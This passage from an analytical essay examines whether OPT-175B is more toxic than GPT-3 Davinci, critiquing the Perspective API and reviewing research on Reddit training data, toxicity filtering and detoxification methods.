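Rescoring on one date makes scores consistent without making them valid. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the Perspective API and concluded that it was never fit for the central role it took on in research. They object partly to the concept of toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as something that drives people out of a discussion. Yet in one experiment they cite, removing toxic posts from people's feeds made them spend less time on social media. Toxic text seems to repel some readers and engage others, so its effect depends on the reader as well as the words.

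They also collected evidence that the API performs poorly outside its intended use. Its best F1 score was 0.33 against human judgements of incivility in tweets by members of Congress. It missed implicit hate speech and flagged replies that argued against hate. It scored one abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

The API scores each continuation without the prompt, so it cannot detect when a continuation completes a vicious sentence with harmless words or quotes an insult to condemn it. This would bias the comparison if the two models differed in how often they wrote such text. They might well differ, since OPT-175B was trained partly on online conversation, where swearing is often friendly. In that case the API would probably exaggerate OPT-175B's toxicity, although nobody seems to have tested this on the two models' output.

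Liang and colleagues knew of many of these faults but chose the API because researchers had studied it closely and its weaknesses were well known, whereas newer classifiers might be better but were largely unproven. That is a reasonable argument for a benchmark that has to score a huge number of texts. It is also easier to defend when comparing two English-language base models than when estimating how much harm either would do. Hartmann and colleagues themselves acknowledge that the API outperformed academic models at detecting hate speech in realistic conditions, and that its faults are unusually visible because Jigsaw published so much about it.

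The argument is weaker for small differences. A consistent tool with moderate errors can distinguish a model with a rate of 4% from one with a rate of 1%. The argument is much less convincing for 0.027 against 0.024, because a slight difference in slang or subject matter could account for the whole gap.

### What researchers can still repeat

Nobody can now repeat Meta's test through the ordinary OpenAI interface because OpenAI shut down the original Davinci on 4 January 2024, according to its *Deprecations*. OpenAI recommended davinci-002 as a replacement, but that is a different model, and its own shutdown was scheduled for 28 September 2026. By November 2026, OpenAI no longer listed davinci-002 among upcoming shutdowns. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, but it doesn't promise this for any particular model.

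After the Perspective API closes on 31 December 2026, nobody will be able to score new text with it or recheck old scores. Jigsaw set February 2026 as the cut-off for new access requests and offers no help moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets as a fixed point of comparison. They recommend that new studies use human ratings where possible, or open classifiers whose versions researchers can record.

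The continuations HELM collected from both models are public, so researchers can still score them with a different classifier, or ask people to rate them without saying which model wrote each one. Either method would test whether HELM's ranking depends on the Perspective API. Comparing the models' scores prompt by prompt would show how much of the gap is due to chance.

Researchers could also approximate Meta's test more closely. Gehman and colleagues released the continuations they collected from GPT-3 in 2020, with 25 per prompt and nucleus sampling at 0.9. Anyone with OPT-175B's parameters could have it continue the same prompts with the same settings and score both sets with one classifier. The main weakness would be that OpenAI may have changed Davinci between 2020 and Meta's test in 2022.

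## Whether social media text explains the result

HELM's results make it doubtful that OPT-175B is more toxic than Davinci, but in Meta's later tests OPT-175B was more than twice as toxic as LLaMA 7B. Zhang and colleagues suspected social media text, which could still explain why OPT's output is as toxic as it is.

### OPT's training data

OPT's training corpus contains about 180 billion tokens, or 800 gigabytes of text. Some of it comes from the data used to train RoBERTa, an earlier language model: more than 10,000 unpublished books (BookCorpus), story-like web pages, and news articles up to September 2021. The corpus also includes eight of the 22 sources in the Pile, a public text collection. These are Common Crawl pages, pages linked from Reddit (OpenWebText2), Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg books, film subtitles, patents, mathematics problems, and discussions from the technology forum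 Hacker News. The rest is a subset of the Pushshift Reddit corpus.

Reddit conversations branch when several people reply to the same comment, but a language model learns from text in a single sequence. The researchers therefore kept only the longest chain of comments in each thread, which cut the Reddit text by about 66%. If arguments tend to run longer than friendly exchanges, this rule would have raised the proportion of hostile text, but the researchers do not report checking this.

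"OPT: Open Pre-trained Transformer Language Models" gives no figure for Reddit's share of the corpus. It calls Reddit "a primary data source", which suggests a large share, and refers readers to the released code for details missing from the paper. Reddit's share of the training might also differ from its share of the corpus. The training schedule covered 300 billion tokens, so some text must have been repeated, and the paper does not say whether every source was repeated equally.

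### How "unmoderated" the Reddit text was

Reddit introduced volunteer moderators in 2008 and built an automatic moderation bot into the site in 2015, according to *Bottom-up Systems at Scale* (Bhattacharya, Yoon and colleagues, 2024). It is unclear whether OPT's training data included the comments that the moderators and the bot removed.

Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues (2020) report in *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* that the Pushshift archive holds 5.6 billion comments posted between June 2005 and April 2019. According to *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025), Pushshift stores comments as people post them, except those that bots remove at once. If a human moderator removes a comment later, the entry stays but a "removed" label replaces the text. Bhattacharya and colleagues count these labels to measure how often moderators intervene.

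Researchers who want the removed text have had to save it themselves. For *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019), researchers recorded new comments for ten months, checked a day after recording each one whether it was gone, and recovered 4.6 million that moderators had removed.

If Meta's copy worked the same way, it lacked most of the text that moderators had taken down, so calling it "unmoderated" is misleading. But moderators remove only a small share of comments, about 1.9% of roughly 1.5 million English comments from 48 communities in *Multilingual Content Moderation* (2023). They also enforce their own community's rules, so abuse that a community tolerates stays up.

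Reddit's strongest moderation measure, banning a whole community, may not have affected the corpus. Gehman and colleagues note that banned communities disappear from the website but remain in the public data dumps. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether their part of Pushshift included any of these communities. They also report no toxicity filter of their own, so the text is probably better described as "lightly moderated" than "unmoderated".

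### What GPT-3 and LLaMA learned from

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) lists the approximate make-up of several models' training data, but not OPT's. Its "dialogue" category covers forums, social media and other conversations.

| Share of training data (%) | GPT-3 | LLaMA | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 82 | 82 | 28 |
| Dialogue | none listed | 2 | 50 |
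| Books | 16 | 4.5 | 13 |
| Wikipedia | 3 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Code | none listed | 4.5 | 5 |
| Academic text | none listed | 2.5 | none listed |

GPT-3 and LLaMA fit Meta's explanation. LLaMA's training data contained very little conversation, and LLaMA 7B was much less toxic than OPT-175B. GPT-3's training data contained no Reddit comments, although OpenAI used links posted on Reddit to choose some of the web pages in it.

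Some of the linked pages were also toxic. Gehman and colleagues scored the documents in WebText, the collection of linked pages that OpenAI used for GPT-2 and later expanded for GPT-3. They found that 4.3% were toxic, even though OpenAI had blocked links from some offensive communities. The rate was 2.1% in OpenWebText Corpus, the public imitation of WebText that supplied their prompts. WebText included at least 40,000 documents that users had shared in r/The_Donald, a community to which Reddit had restricted access, and 4,000 from the banned r/WhiteRights. GPT-3 therefore probably learned from some of the pages shared in these communities, though not from the comments on them.

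Books are another possible source of OPT's toxicity. GPT-1, which OpenAI trained on BookCorpus, was the most toxic of the five models in the 2020 study, and Gehman and colleagues connect this with the high toxicity of the books. OPT's training data also includes BookCorpus, and Longpre and colleagues found that books were the most toxic part of the Pile. But GPT-3's data was 16% books, so books do not obviously explain the difference in toxicity between the two models.

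### The difficulty with PaLM

The main problem for Meta's explanation is that PaLM was trained on more social media text than OPT-175B, yet is less toxic in Meta's own chart. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2024) describes PaLM's training data as 780 billion words, half of them from social media conversation. That half is more than twice the size of OPT's entire corpus.

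The amount of social media text therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The natural reply is that its quality matters more. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model's toxicity T were a weighted average of the toxicity of its sources:

T = r·s + (1 − r)·o

Here r is the share of social media text, s is how often that text is toxic, and o is how often the rest is toxic. If r = 0.5, s = 4% and o = 1%, then T is 2.5%. A model with a quarter social media text and the same o would also reach 2.5% if its social media text were toxic 7% of the time. Real models don't average their sources this neatly, but the example shows how OPT could be more toxic than PaLM with a smaller share of social media text, if that text was considerably more toxic.

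It is unclear whether OPT-175B's social media text was worse than PaLM's. Google filtered PaLM's web pages for quality, using a classifier that favours text resembling Wikipedia, books and selected websites, but Longpre and colleagues list no toxicity filter for PaLM. When they applied the same classifier to C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, the resulting models generated 7% to 11% more toxic text. The quality filter is therefore a poor explanation for PaLM's lower toxicity, although this result concerns web pages and is little evidence of how Google chose the conversations.

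PaLM differs from OPT in language as well as in conversation data and size, since about 22% of PaLM's data was in languages other than English. PaLM is good evidence against a simple rule that more social media text means more toxicity, but weaker evidence that Reddit had no effect on OPT.

### Why comparing finished models is not enough

Any two of these models differ in dozens of ways, including their other data sources, removal of duplicates, length of training and training settings. OPT-175B's training was unusually eventful, with Meta's researchers repeatedly lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) and restarting from earlier versions. A difference in toxicity is the combined effect of everything that differs, and four or five models are far too few to separate the causes statistically.

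The direct test would be to train OPT twice, with and without Reddit, and keep everything else the same. The researchers would have to either replace the missing Reddit text or accept a smaller corpus. Nobody is known to have done this. It would be very expensive at full size, because Meta used 992 high-end processors for about two months to train OPT-175B. But Zhang and colleagues could have measured Reddit's effect on toxicity with 1.3-billion-parameter models, which they had already used to find out which parts of the Pile made training unstable.

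### Experiments that change only the text

Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on about 150,000 web documents selected to be either toxic or non-toxic. On non-toxic prompts, GPT-2's toxicity probability rose from 0.48 to 0.77 after training on the toxic documents and fell to 0.23 after training on the non-toxic ones. This is clear evidence that training text affects toxicity, but text added at the end of training may have more influence than the same text mixed in from the start.

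Longpre and colleagues instead trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters from scratch, each on a different version of C4 or the Pile. In one set of experiments, they scored C4's documents with the Perspective API, removed those above a chosen score, and trained a new model on the rest. They then measured each model's toxicity probability on RealToxicityPrompts. They also trained each model on three hate speech datasets to see how well it could learn to identify toxic text.

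| Documents removed from C4 | Text left | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Change in detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 84.6% | 41.8% | 0 |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | 71.3% | 34.8% | −1.6 |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | 65.2% | 30.0% | −1.8 |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | 55.0% | 19.8% | −5.2 |
| Below 0.06 (the least toxic) | 92% | 87.8% | 49.6% | +1.4 |

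Removing toxic text made the models less likely to write it and slightly worse at recognising it, while removing the mildest text had the opposite effect. Zhang and colleagues proposed this pattern.

Longpre and colleagues also removed whole categories from the Pile. Without the "Social" category, toxicity probability fell from 88.9% to 85.4% on toxic prompts and rose from 45.4% to 47.2% on non-toxic ones. Removing books, or the web pages linked from Reddit, lowered overall toxicity by 5% to 6%. These results are at most weak evidence against Meta's explanation, because the Social category contains no Reddit comments and made up only 1.2% of the training text. It consists of chat logs, emails, subtitles, parliamentary debates and Hacker News. Longpre and colleagues trained each version only once, so small differences may be chance.

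### Adding 4chan to clean text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, came closer to testing social media text. They trained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of text from C4 plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme content. The 4chan posts made up 0% to 25% of the training data, in steps of five percentage points, and the full training sets ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models at each level, with different random seeds (the starting values for the random parts of training).

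With 10% 4chan text, the toxicity score (0 to 100) on RealToxicityPrompts rose from 31.15 to 46.08. On ToxiGen, a set of statements about minority groups, it rose from 41.40 to 49.50. The models also became steadily better at detecting toxic text as the 4chan share grew. The amount of clean text stayed the same, so a loss of clean text cannot explain the increase in toxicity.

The experiment strongly supports the general mechanism behind Meta's suspicion, but it can't show how much Reddit contributed to OPT's toxicity. Li and colleagues chose 4chan because it is almost entirely toxic. Most Reddit comments are ordinary conversation, so the same share of Reddit text would probably have a smaller effect. They also added 4chan to a relatively clean collection, while OPT's other sources already included toxic books and web pages, so adding Reddit may have made less difference.

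It is harder to judge how much the difference in model size matters. OPT-175B has about 175 times as many parameters as the small model and was trained on roughly seven to nine times as much text. Toxicity changed little with size among the OPT models that Meta later tested, which suggests that a small model is a reasonable guide to the direction of the effect. It is less clear whether the effect would be as large in OPT-175B.

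### The dispute over filtering

Li and colleagues argue against automatically removing toxic text before training, even if that text makes a model more toxic. Their experiments suggest that a model trained on some toxic text is easier to correct afterwards, and companies rarely offer a base model to the public without further training.

Their explanation concerns how a model represents concepts internally. Each concept, or feature, corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of the model's internal values. A model has more features than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of feature i as its greatest overlap with any other feature:

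Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j other than i

Each v is a direction of length 1, so E is 0 when a feature is at right angles to all the others and 1 when it lies along the same line as another. In a tiny artificial model with 12 features and four dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it. If toxicity behaves the same way, a model trained on more toxic text should have a more distinct direction for it, and suppressing that direction should do less damage to everything else. In Olmo-1B, simple classifiers applied to the model's internal values did detect toxicity better after training with 4chan text, but only by about one percentage point on average.

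Li and colleagues then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. Steering shifts some of a model's internal values away from the toxic direction as it generates text. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour the preferred response in each pair. The loss in the table measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text, so a lower value is better.

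| Treatment | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 31.00 | 24.84 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.00 | 25.78 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
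| DPO | 29.67 | 13.02 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The DPO result is the most impressive because toxicity is less than half as high at almost the same loss. Every share of 4chan text from 5% to 20% gave a toxicity score below 20 after DPO, so the result does not depend on picking the best share.

The advantage under stronger steering is less certain, because steering raised the 4chan model's loss more. With medium steering, its toxicity was 14.28 and its loss was 2.85, about the same as the clean model's 13.33 and 2.88 with strong steering. In that comparison, the 4chan model was still clearly better on ToxiGen, at 8.19 against 19.82.

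Li and colleagues also attacked the models with 200 prompts designed to force harmful output. Under strong steering, the attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time against the 4chan model and 46% against the clean one. With 200 prompts, that gap is only about 1.5 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. Li and colleagues describe their work as giving "a definitive answer" on whether to filter, which is too strong a claim for experiments on one small model.

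The case for filtering is strongest when people will use or modify the base model. Meta released OPT-175B without mitigations, so anyone who used it unchanged had a model comparable to the untreated ones, in which 4chan text raised toxicity by almost half. Later corrections can also be undone. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which safety training bypassed a model's ability to write toxic text without removing it, and in which even harmless further training weakened the safeguards. They see this as a reason to teach a model more about toxicity from the start. It is also a reason to filter the training data of a model whose parameters are available to outsiders, because they would have less toxic behaviour to restore.

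Light filtering also need not reduce performance much. When Longpre and colleagues removed the 5% of C4 that scored above 0.9 for toxicity, toxic generation fell by 9% and average performance on question answering by only 0.7%. With the strictest filter, toxic generation fell by 52% and question answering performance by 2.7%, perhaps partly because the filter removed 39% of the text. They concluded that developers should prioritize a model's ability to identify toxicity and reduce its toxic output after initial training.

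Gehman and colleagues warn that filtering with the Perspective API could remove text by African American authors because the classifier is biased, and that the resulting model might serve those users less well. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers who examined C4 disagreed about filtering. One group advised against it because it left too little text from American minority communities, while another wanted stricter filters because hate speech and sexual content remained.
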